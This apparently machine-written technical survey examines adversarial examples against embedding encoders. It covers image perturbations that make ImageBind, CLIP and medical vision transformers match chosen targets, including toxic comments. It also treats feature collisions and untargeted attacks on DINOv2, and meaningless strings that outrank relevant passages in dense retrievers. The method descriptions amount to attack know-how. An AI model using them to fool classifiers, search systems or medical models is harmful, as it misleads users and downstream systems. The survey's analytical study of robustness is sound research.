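# Adversarial examples in the embedding spaces of neural networks: how common they are and why they exist

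## What counts as an adversarial example for an embedding

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, although a person notices nothing wrong. Research began with classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "panda" to a photograph, and still focuses mostly on them. Encoders have the same weakness. An encoder is a network that turns an image, a sound or a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its embedding. Other systems (image search, face recognition, image generators, chatbots that accept pictures) work from the embedding and often never receive the original input.

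Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) give a typical case in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. They changed the pixels in photographs of cats so slightly that the altered pictures look the same as the originals. ImageBind, a Meta model that places images, texts and sounds in one shared space, gave the altered pictures nearly the same embeddings as a racing car, a dog, a tiger, a panda and a zebra. When they used the unmodified model as a classifier, it gave each picture the matching wrong label.

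An encoder is a function f that maps an input of m numbers to an embedding of n numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has m = 150,528, and ImageBind's embeddings have n = 1,024.

### Similarity scores, zero-shot labels and budgets

Engineers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors drop out.

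Cosine similarity also lets an encoder classify images without any training on the labels, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per label ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a truck"), runs each through a text encoder that shares the image encoder's embedding space, and gives the image the label whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to it. The margins can be small. For CLIP, OpenAI's encoder for images and text, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a natural photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25. Because a shift of a few hundredths may be enough to change the zero-shot label, a changed label is weak evidence that the embedding has moved far. Matching the embedding of a chosen target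 is a much harder test, because all 1,024 numbers have to match.

We also need to define "slightly changed" numerically. If δ is the change to the input, a norm ‖δ‖ measures its size, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Most papers use the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for small images, lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

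A perturbation budget means little without its norm, because different norms allow different changes. If a perturbation changes each of the image's 150,528 numbers by the full 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its ℓ2 length is about 12.2. But an ℓ2 budget of 12.2 would also allow 49 pixels to change from black to white while the rest stayed the same, which anyone would see.

### From fooled labels to copied features

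Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that deep networks have this weakness and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. In one set of assorted photographs, every image was classified as "ostrich" after the change. They also fooled a car detector trained on the fixed features of a network that had learned without labels, which was early evidence that the weakness wasn't limited to classifiers trained end to end. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that plain linear classifiers have the same problem. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016, first posted in November 2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*,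 changed images to copy another image's internal features instead of to produce a wrong label. They called the results "feature adversaries", as opposed to "label adversaries". Rozsa, Günther and Boult (November 2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, applied a faster method to face recognition, and *FAME* (2026) still uses that method on face embeddings. Hand-designed features have a similar weakness. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites earlier work by Tatu and colleagues in which added noise gave any two images nearly identical descriptors under SIFT, a method that involves no neural network.

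### Input perturbations, collisions and activation perturbations

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example for a classifier as an altered input x̃ that is a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a real input x and on which the network gives the wrong output. The output comes from a finite list of labels, and the attack succeeds when the label changes. An embedding has no such label, and researchers have reported at least three different kinds of finding about embeddings and internal vectors under the heading of adversarial examples.

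An input perturbation δ is a small change to the input itself, such as the pixels of an image, and is the closest equivalent of the classic attack. An untargeted attacker tries to move f(x + δ) far from f(x). A targeted attacker tries to bring f(x + δ) close to f(x_t), where x_t is any input the attacker chooses, and the search for such a δ is called embedding matching. An embedding has no boundary past which it becomes wrong, so researchers have to choose a distance by which to judge success. Sabour and colleagues used the average distance between the features of two ordinary images of the same class, and found that only 8% of their altered images stayed closer to the original than that. Rozsa and colleagues used the distance at which a face-recognition system would wrongly accept one casual impostor in a thousand. Both choices are sensible, but they are not interchangeable, because a face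 that falls within the acceptance threshold may still be some way from the target's embedding.

A collision is a pair of clearly different inputs with the same or nearly the same embedding. Every successful targeted perturbation produces one (the altered cat and the racing car), but not every collision comes from such a perturbation, because neither input has to be close to a natural image. Salman and colleagues also started from random noise and altered it to have the embedding of a photograph. The result looks nothing like the photograph, so the two form a collision, but it is not an invisible change to a natural image.

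Merging some inputs is harmless or even desirable. An encoder takes in far more numbers than it puts out, so it has a null space, a set of input directions along which the embedding doesn't change to first order. Two photographs of the same cat in slightly different light should get nearly the same embedding. A collision, where two inputs share an embedding, is a fault only when a person judges that the inputs differ in a way that matters. A classifier is supposed to give all pictures of cats the same label, but users expect an encoder to preserve finer differences.

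An activation perturbation is applied directly to a network's activations instead of its input. The network's output can be written as g(h(x)), where x is the input, h is the early part of the network and g is the later part. The experimenter adds a vector to h(x) and runs g on the result, even if no input would produce it. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, did this to language models and found that controlling the activations of a single token (a word or piece of a word) could determine up to about 100 of the tokens that followed.

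There is no altered picture or sentence here for a person to inspect, so "imperceptible" has no meaning. The attacker also needs write access to the model's internals. Such results measure how strongly the later layers respond to a change in their input. They don't show whether someone who can only type text or upload a picture could produce the same internal state.

### Why a changed embedding spreads

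Matching a target input's embedding goes further than flipping one classifier's label, because it affects every downstream system that reads only the embedding. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement as two stages: the encoder computes e = f(x), and a downstream system φ computes its answer y = φ(e). If a perturbation δ makes f(x + δ) equal f(x_t), the embedding of the target x_t, then φ(f(x + δ)) equals φ(f(x_t)) for any such φ. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about φ, which may not have been built yet.

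Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering images and sounds without using any information about the downstream systems. The altered inputs misled zero-shot classification, audio retrieval, image generation and text generation. On the zero-shot tasks with ImageBind and a second encoder, AudioCLIP, they report success above 99% at standard budgets. They could also push an altered input closer to its target than related inputs are to each other. This is possible because even related inputs, such as a photograph of a dog and a recording of a bark, have low similarity scores in the shared space, and an optimiser can reach higher ones.

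The algebra above holds only for exact matches, but real matches are approximate, and a downstream system may react to the remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore object to earlier work that reported only high similarity between embeddings. They argue that an attack on an image generator counts only if the generated picture shows the target.

### Four measures of prevalence

Salman and colleagues write that adversarial examples "exist almost everywhere", because their search succeeded on every image they used. How common this makes them depends on which quantity one measures. There are at least four candidates, and their values can differ widely for the same encoder.

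The most direct measure is the success rate over randomly drawn pairs of start and target inputs, with a stated limit on the size of the change. Sabour and colleagues drew 100 such pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, allowed each pixel value to move by at most 10 steps out of 255, and matched the features of a late layer in a network called CaffeNet. The altered image took the target's class in 95 cases and kept its original class in none. The success rate on five other networks was 97% to 100%. With only 100 pairs, sampling error alone means the CaffeNet rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, and sharing a class is a looser criterion than having an equal embedding. Still, the design is the right one because it uses random pairs and a fixed limit, and it counts failures.

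The experiment by Rozsa and colleagues is larger but harder to interpret as a measure of prevalence. They hand-picked twelve faces and tried to make each one match every identity in a set of 2,622. Every attempt succeeded against systems that compare embeddings by Euclidean or cosine distance, and about 98% succeeded against the classifier built into the same network. This suggests that the embedding-based systems were easier to fool. But the faces were not a random sample, and the attack was limited to 500 search steps with no cap on the change to the pixels (they scored visibility afterwards).

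The measured success rate is a lower bound on how often adversarial perturbations exist, because a search can miss one that does. Salvatore and colleagues make the equivalent point about robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after every attack within the budget. Any estimate of it from actual attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack may fool the classifier on more images.

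Another approach drops the budget and measures how far a typical input lies from its nearest adversarial neighbour. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines this distance for classifiers as the average of ‖r*(x)‖, where r*(x) is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x. For an encoder, the natural counterpart is the smallest perturbation that brings the embedding within a stated tolerance of the target's. Szegedy and colleagues measured similar distances on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Average changes of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero.

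The same two networks look almost invulnerable when measured by the share of random perturbations that succeed. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused error rates of 5.0% and 4.3%. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits under noise so heavy that a person can hardly read them, and the classifier still gets about half of them right.

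Dimension accounts for much of the gap. An adversarial perturbation lies entirely along a direction that works, whereas a random vector of length L in m dimensions has a component of only about L/√m along any one fixed direction. That is 1/28 of its length for a 784-pixel digit and about 1/388 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

A set can fill very little of a space and still be close to every point in it. If a sheet of paper a tenth of a millimetre thick were folded back and forth across a whole room, with its layers two centimetres apart, it would fill only half a per cent of the room, yet no point would be more than about a centimetre from it. Thinner paper would fill even less and be just as close. A point chosen at random would almost never fall inside the paper, but could always reach it by moving straight towards the nearest layer. Szegedy and colleagues suggested something similar about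 adversarial examples, which they described as extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", and so near virtually every test image. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

Some theorems about classifiers derive adversarial examples from the volume of regions in high-dimensional space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the region belonging to one chosen target may occupy only a small fraction of the input space, in which case the basic arguments do not carry over directly. The same problem arises when the goal is to match a particular target embedding.

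The remaining measure is the dimension of the adversarial set: the number of independent directions in which one can move and still be inside it. Researchers estimate it from samples, and Salvatore and colleagues use two estimators. The participation ratio starts from the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal axes and computes

d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j².

If k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, d equals k. The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension locally. It divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, a ratio that tends towards 1 as the dimension rises. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

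These estimators can give different results for the same set. The folded paper is a two-dimensional surface up close, so with enough samples the two-nearest-neighbour method would return roughly 2. But its folds spread it through the whole room, so its variance is substantial along all three axes, and in a cubical room its participation ratio is about 3. A set can therefore have a participation ratio close to the full number of input dimensions and still take up hardly any volume.

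## Finding images that match a chosen embedding

Embedding matching works much like training a neural network, except that the optimiser changes the pixels instead of the weights. It compares the image's embedding with the target's and adjusts every pixel slightly to bring the two closer. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the embedding is close to the target's, and the image usually still looks the same to a person. The attacker needs a full copy of the encoder because each adjustment uses derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels.

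### The search, step by step

Call the starting image x₀, its current version x and the target x_t. The loss is half the squared distance between the two embeddings:

L(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖².

It reaches zero only when all n numbers match. To lower it, the optimiser needs the gradient, which says how the loss responds to each pixel value. The gradient comes from the Jacobian J(x), a table of derivatives with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each pixel value:

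∇L(x) = J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(x_t)).

The bracket holds the remaining difference between the embeddings, and the transposed Jacobian translates it back into pixels. Each pixel value's entry adds up its effects on all n embedding numbers, weighted by how far off each number still is. The optimiser then takes a step against the gradient,

x ← x − η ∇L(x),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For ImageBind the Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, about 154 million entries, but nobody has to write it out. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural networks, produces the product of the transposed Jacobian and the remaining difference in one backward pass.

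A toy encoder with two inputs and one output illustrates the search. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with a starting point of (0, 0) and a target embedding of 1. The Jacobian is (3, 1) and the initial difference from the target is −1, so the gradient is (−3, −1). With η = 0.05, the first step leads to (0.15, 0.05), where the embedding is 0.5. Each further step halves the remaining difference, and the search converges to (0.3, 0.1). Many other inputs, such as (0, 1), have an embedding of 1, but (0.3, 0.1) is the closest to the starting point.

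Each step of the search is a combination of the rows of the encoder's Jacobian, so the search doesn't change the image in directions that leave the embedding the same. For a linear encoder, it therefore ends at the matching input nearest to the starting image in the ℓ2 norm. Real encoders are only roughly linear, and only over short distances, so this result isn't guaranteed for them. But the same tendency helps to explain why the search often produces faint changes even when their size isn't limited.

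*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the search that stops when the distance between the embeddings falls below a threshold or the number of steps reaches a maximum. To enforce an ℓ∞ budget ε, it adds a projection after every update, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range. With ε = 0.02, for example, the projection reduces a change of 0.025 to 0.02.

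### From Sabour to LOTS to vision transformers

The 2024 experiments applied an old method to new encoders. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states the problem that Sabour and colleagues posed in 2015, which in the notation used here is to minimise ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ < ε, where f(x) is the output of a chosen layer inside the network. The loss is the same apart from the factor of one half, and the budget ε is part of the problem itself. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues adapted the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients. Sabour and colleagues also converted the altered images' internal features back into pictures, and these resembled the targets, so the features had changed far more than a new label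 would require.

L-BFGS is slow, and Rozsa and colleagues replaced it in 2016 with simple gradient steps. Their method, LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis), divides the gradient by its largest entry, so each step changes at least one pixel value by a full brightness level. Image files store whole brightness levels, so an attack that depends on fractions of a level might fail when someone saves the image. LOTS keeps the fractions while it searches, but tests a rounded copy at every step and stops only when that copy succeeds.

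Rozsa and colleagues used an average embedding of up to 50 photographs as the target for each person. On the cosine-based system, an attack succeeded if the cosine distance was below 0.1544, or the similarity above about 0.85. When they matched embeddings to fool the complete classifier, attacks from each of the twelve starting faces failed on 44 or 45 identities, and these were largely the same identities each time. The researchers suspect that the network already has trouble recognising these people. Distinctive starting faces also needed more visible changes than average ones. A success rate can therefore depend on which targets and starting images the experimenter picks.

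Salman and colleagues use the same loss and gradient. They contrast their procedure with attacks on classifiers and cite neither Sabour nor Rozsa. Their contribution was to apply the method to large pre-trained vision transformers and ask which inputs these encoders treat as the same. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another.

### Matching photographs on ImageBind

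ImageBind's image encoder is a ViT-H vision transformer with 630 million parameters. Salman and colleagues drew images from ImageNet, MS-COCO and Google Open Images. They set no budget and ran the search until the embeddings matched, monitoring the average change per pixel. A run took about 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 3,000 steps at 0.09. They conclude that the learning rate matters little, because the encoder is nearly linear over such short distances. Yet a learning rate ninety times larger cut the number of steps only about eightfold, which suggests that the larger steps made less progress for their size.

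They also applied the search to three versions of CLIP, with embeddings of 512 or 768 numbers, and to the vision transformers BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN, and reported the same outcome on all of them. These checks consist of a few worked examples per model. They say in the captions to some of the ImageNet examples that they chose the images at random and discarded none afterwards, but they don't say how many images they used in all.

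A second paper from the same group, *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024), used every picture in Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with 13,394 images in ten easily distinguished classes, such as parachutes and churches. ImageBind's zero-shot classification was right for 99.38% of them. The researchers then altered each image nine times, once for each of the other classes, for a total of 120,546 matches. They report that all of them succeeded with invisible changes, and that ImageBind's accuracy on the altered images was 0%.

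This is the largest experiment of its kind among these studies, but its 120,546 matches share only ten targets. For each class, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all its images and used the image closest to that average as the target. Rozsa and colleagues found that some targets are harder to reach than others, and ten images chosen for being typical of their classes are unlikely to include the hard ones.

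It is less clear how close the matches came, because the paper doesn't give the distribution of final similarities over all 120,546 runs. In the run that it plots as typical, the cosine similarity to the target reached 0.98. At that similarity, two embeddings of equal length still differ by about a fifth of that length, so the match is close but not exact. The new labels had probabilities very near 1, but these only show that the right sentence scored far higher than the other nine.

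The researchers measured how visible the changes were on 1,000 random examples from each of the three photograph collections, using two standard scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel change in decibels, and a higher value means a fainter change. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical images score 1. Average PSNR was 46 to 49 dB, and average SSIM was 0.980 to 0.985. A PSNR of 47 dB means a typical pixel change of about one brightness level out of 255. On a 224-by-224 image, this gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, compared with a maximum of 12.2 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

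A small amount of random noise also undid most of the matches. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to ten original images, one per class, ImageBind still classified every noisy copy correctly at a standard deviation of 0.3. Altered images kept their false label at 0.02, but at 0.03, a tenth of the level used on the originals, most of them went back to their true class.

The researchers turned this into a detector that adds noise to an image, classifies it again, and flags it if the label changes. On Imagenette, the detector was right every time for noise standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.3, but no better than chance at 0.02. They tested it only on images from the ordinary search. An attacker who knew about the detector could average the loss over many noisy copies to look for a perturbation that survives the noise, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

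### Matching photographs to arbitrary texts

When images and texts share an embedding space, the target can also be a text, whose embedding replaces f(x_t) in the loss. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, matched ImageNet photographs to short toxic comments (68 of one token, 332 of two tokens and 592 of three). They report a success rate of 100% for all three groups. The search took longer than with image targets, about 8,000 steps at the higher learning rate and about 40,000 at the lower one. They also altered pictures of a stop sign, a bridge and a tunnel, among others, so that the encoder matched each to the sign "speed limit 70".

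The researchers gave ImageBind the altered image and the list of comments, and counted a success if the model ranked the intended comment first, so a success is only a classification result. A separate plot gives better evidence of closeness. In it, the similarities between altered images and their assigned comments fell entirely outside the range of similarities between different comments.

The design is roughly the reverse of the Imagenette experiment. There are 992 targets, but the paper doesn't give the number of starting photographs, and the only complete results it prints are for one picture of a strawberry matched to all 68 one-token comments. Together, the two experiments cover many starting images and many targets, but neither draws both at random, which Sabour and colleagues had done for their 100 pairs.

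The reported sizes of the changes are not quite consistent. The mean ℓ2 distortions are 0.98, 0.83 and 0.47 for comments of one, two and three tokens. But the paper also reports that 4,500 pixels changed by more than 0.03, 795 by more than 0.05, and so on up to a single pixel that changed by more than 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those counts imply an ℓ2 length of at least 2.4. The average PSNR of 43 dB for the same kind of pair implies a length of about 2.7. Perhaps the counts come from an unusual image, or the ℓ2 figures use a different scale. All of these lengths would be small by the usual standards, but the reported means are not a reliable measure of distance.

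### Retinal photographs under a fixed budget

The medical-imaging study by Shams and colleagues is the only one of the group's four that limited how much an image could change, and its results are the least perfect. They fine-tuned MIL-VT, a vision transformer for retinal photographs, on two datasets. APTOS2019 grades damage from diabetes on a five-step scale, and RFMiD2020 separates healthy eyes from diseased ones. The model turns an input of 442,368 numbers into an embedding of 384. They paired randomly selected test images with images that had a different diagnosis and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.02 or 0.10.

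Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 5–6% on APTOS2019, and from 87.2% to 26–27% on RFMiD2020. The model gave the altered image the target's true diagnosis in 73–76% of cases. With a second model, MedViT, on two collections of small images, this rate was 85.5% for blood cells and 73.5% for skin lesions. The study doesn't report how many retinal images it tested, but there were probably about 200 from each dataset, because the APTOS2019 percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 199 and the RFMiD2020 percentages to whole numbers out of 200.

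Shams and colleagues write that they matched the embeddings closely in every case, and they attribute the failures mainly to the classifier's own errors. This explanation can be checked, because an altered image with exactly the target's embedding would get the same label as the target, right or wrong. The success rate would then equal the classifier's accuracy on the targets, which should be about 87% for RFMiD2020. The actual rate was 73% to 74%, and chance would not usually produce a 13-point gap with 200 images. For APTOS2019 the gap is only 5 to 7 points, which could be chance.

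The average cosine similarity between altered image and target was 0.84 for APTOS2019, 0.77 for RFMiD2020, 0.87 for skin lesions and 0.93 for blood cells. A similarity of 0.77 is an angle of about 40 degrees. The embeddings had moved far from the originals (similarity had dropped to between 0.20 and 0.37), but many did not reach their targets. Raising the budget fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, changed the success rates by no more than a point, so the budget doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Another possible cause is that MIL-VT computes two embeddings for each image, and each run matched only one of them.

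PSNR averaged 42.6 and 43.5 dB across 1,000 examples from each retinal collection, which indicates faint changes. The study says that its limit on the changes should keep them from altering an image's meaning for a medical expert, but it doesn't report showing the images to any experts.

### Attacks that only push an embedding away

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system doesn't need a target embedding. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues tested how much an untargeted attack damages systems built on a shared encoder. Their search minimizes the cosine similarity between the altered image's embedding and the original one. They first subtract the average embedding of a set of training images from both, because some encoders' embeddings all point in roughly the same direction and would otherwise look similar whatever the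 attack did. The search takes 50 steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They save each altered image as a PNG file and reload it before testing, and they compare attacks at a fixed PSNR of 40 dB.

The authors call these attacks task-agnostic because the search uses only the encoder and never the system that reads its output. They compared them with attacks designed for one task, using DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained without labels, in its small version:

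| Attack on the small DINOv2 encoder | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Task-agnostic, on the summary vector | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Task-agnostic, on the patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Designed for classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Designed for segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Segmentation means labelling each region of an image, and its score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. The attack on the patch vectors, which describe individual parts of the image, came close to the best specialised attack on both classification and segmentation. The attack designed for segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

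The attacks also lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a set of ImageNet-style photographs from 55.95% to 0.03%. In a search for photographs of Oxford buildings, the same small DINOv2 encoder's precision score on the easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6, and the largest version's fell from 85.2 to 7.4. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the image encoder inside PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about pictures, without using its language model. PaliGemma's score on one measure of caption quality dropped from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes/no questions only dropped from 95.9% to 76.0%, perhaps because many such questions are easy to guess.

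The study covers the broadest range of models, 18 encoders with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and has the most consistent limits. But it tests whether an attacker can make an embedding wrong, while the matching experiments test whether an attacker can make it equal a given target. Many embeddings are wrong and only one equals the target, so success in this study doesn't show whether the attacker could have chosen the resulting embedding. The study also reports that its perturbations don't survive resizing or flipping, which limits their use outside the laboratory.

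### Very different images with the same features

The same search finds collisions when the attacker starts from an arbitrary image or from several different ones. Salman and colleagues matched pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry to one photograph of a boy holding a tench. All five have nearly the same embedding as the photograph, so they also collide with one another. Their searches from random noise suggest that matching inputs also exist far from any natural photograph.

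This seems to contradict older research, in which several groups reconstructed recognisable images from hand-designed features and from the early layers of neural networks. Those reconstructions suggest that the features nearly determine the image. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* proposes that the two findings are compatible because the collisions depend on adversarial noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Only a few natural-looking images may share a given set of features, even though far more inputs in the full space of pixel values do.

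Colliding inputs can also form connected sets. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, traced this to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so that −0.1 and −50 both become zero. The input to a single layer of these units can therefore change without changing the output, as long as the positive units keep their values and the negative units stay negative. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, so the inputs that satisfy them form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Any blend of two inputs in the polytope is also in it, and so gives the same output.

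Li, Zhang and Malik searched deep networks and report finding polytopes of inputs with nearly the same features around practically any example. Their result complements the matching experiments, which return a single image per run. These inputs are the reverse of the usual adversarial example, since a large change to the input has almost no effect on the network's features.

Salman and colleagues similarly describe subspaces whose inputs share an embedding. Their experiments follow individual paths. For example, along a straight line from an original image to its altered copy, the embedding's similarity to the original changes roughly in proportion to the distance covered. This supports the idea that one embedding changes smoothly into another, but it doesn't measure the size of the region where the embeddings match.

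### How far "almost everywhere" holds

The two papers use "almost everywhere" to describe a series of successful searches. In mathematics, the phrase means at every point except for a set of zero volume, which no finite number of searches could establish. The conclusions that the successes support depend on how the researchers sampled the pairs.

The Imagenette experiment provides the best evidence about starting images. The search never failed on any of its 13,394 images. If these were a random sample of similar photographs, the failure rate for each of the ten targets would be below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. This is a strong result for clear photographs from ten easy classes and ten typical targets, but it doesn't extend to arbitrary targets, and still less to arbitrary points in pixel space, nearly all of which are meaningless noise. The evidence for noise images consists of examples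 that the search matched to a photograph, without a count.

The first two ImageBind studies give no similarity threshold for a match and no limit on how much an image could change. The changes were judged invisible by eye, with PSNR and SSIM on samples as further support. Both measures are averages over an image, so they can miss a small visible blemish. Neither study describes an experiment in which people tried to tell the altered images from the originals. For a success rate at a stated limit on the change, a reader has to use Sabour's 100 pairs or the lower rates from the retinal images.

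None of the encoders in these studies had been trained to resist adversarial examples. Salman and colleagues write that the effect of such training on their text matching was still under investigation. The phrase therefore applies at most to encoders with ordinary training.

Of the four measures of prevalence, the experiments mainly report the success rate. Each successful match also gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest matching input. The PSNR figures imply that the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest match on ImageBind is at most about 1.4 to 1.9. This bound applies to photographs like those in the samples and to embeddings that match as closely as those the search found. The true average may be much smaller, since nobody looked for the shortest perturbation. The noise tests measure how stable a label is and don't estimate how often a random perturbation would produce a match.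 The paper refers to whole subspaces of matching images but doesn't estimate their dimension.

A successful search shows that, for that pair of original and target, a slightly altered version of the original can match the target's embedding. Anyone with the encoder can check this by computing the altered image's embedding, measuring its distance from the target's, and comparing the altered image with the original. The check doesn't depend on how the researcher found the image or on whether the linear approximation behind the method is accurate.

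A search can fail for reasons unrelated to the encoder's robustness. The steps may have been too large, or too few (Rozsa and colleagues stopped after 500). The search can also get stuck at a point where the gradient J(x)ᵀ(f(x) − f(x_t)) is zero although the embeddings still differ. No small change to the pixels reduces the loss to first order there, but a search from a slightly different start might avoid that point. Proving that no match exists within a budget would require showing that the encoder maps every image in that region away from the target's embedding, and none of these studies attempts that. The roughly one in four retinal images that did not receive the target's diagnosis may have had a match within the budget that the search failed to find.

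## Collisions and hubs in text and retrieval embeddings

Text encoders read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest edit replaces one token with another, which a reader will usually notice. Text therefore has no direct equivalent of the perturbation budget used for images, where pixel values can change by less than anyone can see. Researchers who study text mostly look for collisions, in which a text with an unrelated meaning, or with none, gets nearly the same embedding as a meaningful one.

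Texts of limited length are finite in number, so their embeddings are separate points, and a target embedding may lie in a gap between them. But twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can form more than 10⁸⁹ sequences, so some may have embeddings very close to the target. There is, however, a proof that language models almost never give two different prompts exactly the same internal state.

### Searching by swapping tokens

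A text encoder first converts each token into a vector, and the similarity score S has a gradient with respect to that vector. Suppose the current token has the vector e_w and a possible replacement has e_v. The gradient gives an estimate of what the swap would gain:

gain ≈ (e_v − e_w) · ∇S.

The estimate is reliable for very small changes, but a swap is a large one. Attackers therefore use the estimate only to shortlist replacements, then run the encoder on each to see which actually raises the score. An early method called HotFlip works this way.

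Another approach treats each position in the text as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The weights are continuous, so the optimiser can adjust them gradually, as it does with pixels. It then has to replace each mixture with a real word, which loses some of the similarity. A third approach uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that increase the similarity.

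### Unrelated texts with high similarity scores

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) introduced the term "semantic collision" for unrelated texts that a model scores as similar. They applied the mixture method to transformer models for four tasks. To keep the collisions off topic, they excluded the content words of the original text and the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to it.

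On 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, 97.3% of the collisions passed as paraphrases, compared with 54.8% for HotFlip. The researchers also inserted collisions into irrelevant news articles that a search system had ranked between 900th and 1,000th. About half of these articles rose into the top ten, while none did with HotFlip.

Most of these models read both texts together and output one score, so they have no separate embeddings that could collide. The clearest exception is a model that chooses the next reply in a conversation. It embeds the conversation and each of 20 possible replies separately, then compares them by dot product. The collision ranked first in 99.8% of 1,000 conversations, with an average score of 23.8, against 17.1 for the correct reply. But a dot product also grows with the length of the vectors, so the collision may have scored higher because its embedding was longer,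 rather than because it pointed in a more similar direction to the conversation's.

The evidence that the texts were unrelated is an automatic similarity measure, BERTScore, which was negative on average for the collisions and positive for true matches. The word filter missed some related words. One of the printed collisions, for a question about cannabis oil and whether its sellers are honest, contains "marijuana" and "Seller".

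### Strings without any meaning

Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, tested dense retrievers on strings made mostly of punctuation and stray letters. Dense retrievers are search systems that embed a query and every passage in a collection, then return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. To create the strings, Gupta changed one random character at a time in a 256-character string and kept each change that brought its embedding closer to the query's, rejecting any string that contained a query word of three or more characters.

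Gupta ran this search for 256 queries from each of seven collections on each of five retrievers, 8,960 searches in all. A search counted as a success if the string scored higher than every passage marked as relevant to the query. Averaged over the seven collections, the results were:

| Retriever | Cosine similarity, best relevant passage | Cosine similarity, meaningless string | Success rate (%) | Range across collections (%) |
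|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 96 | 92–99 |
| BGE-base | 0.78 | 0.84 | 77 | 46–93 |
| Contriever | 0.52 | 0.65 | 85 | 67–99 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 76 | 42–95 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 73 | 19–95 |

In 28 of the 35 combinations of retriever and collection, the median string ranked first in the collection. Random strings almost never succeeded, so gibberish does not rank highly in general. The strings did worst on ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, where three of the retrievers scored the relevant passages higher than the strings on average.

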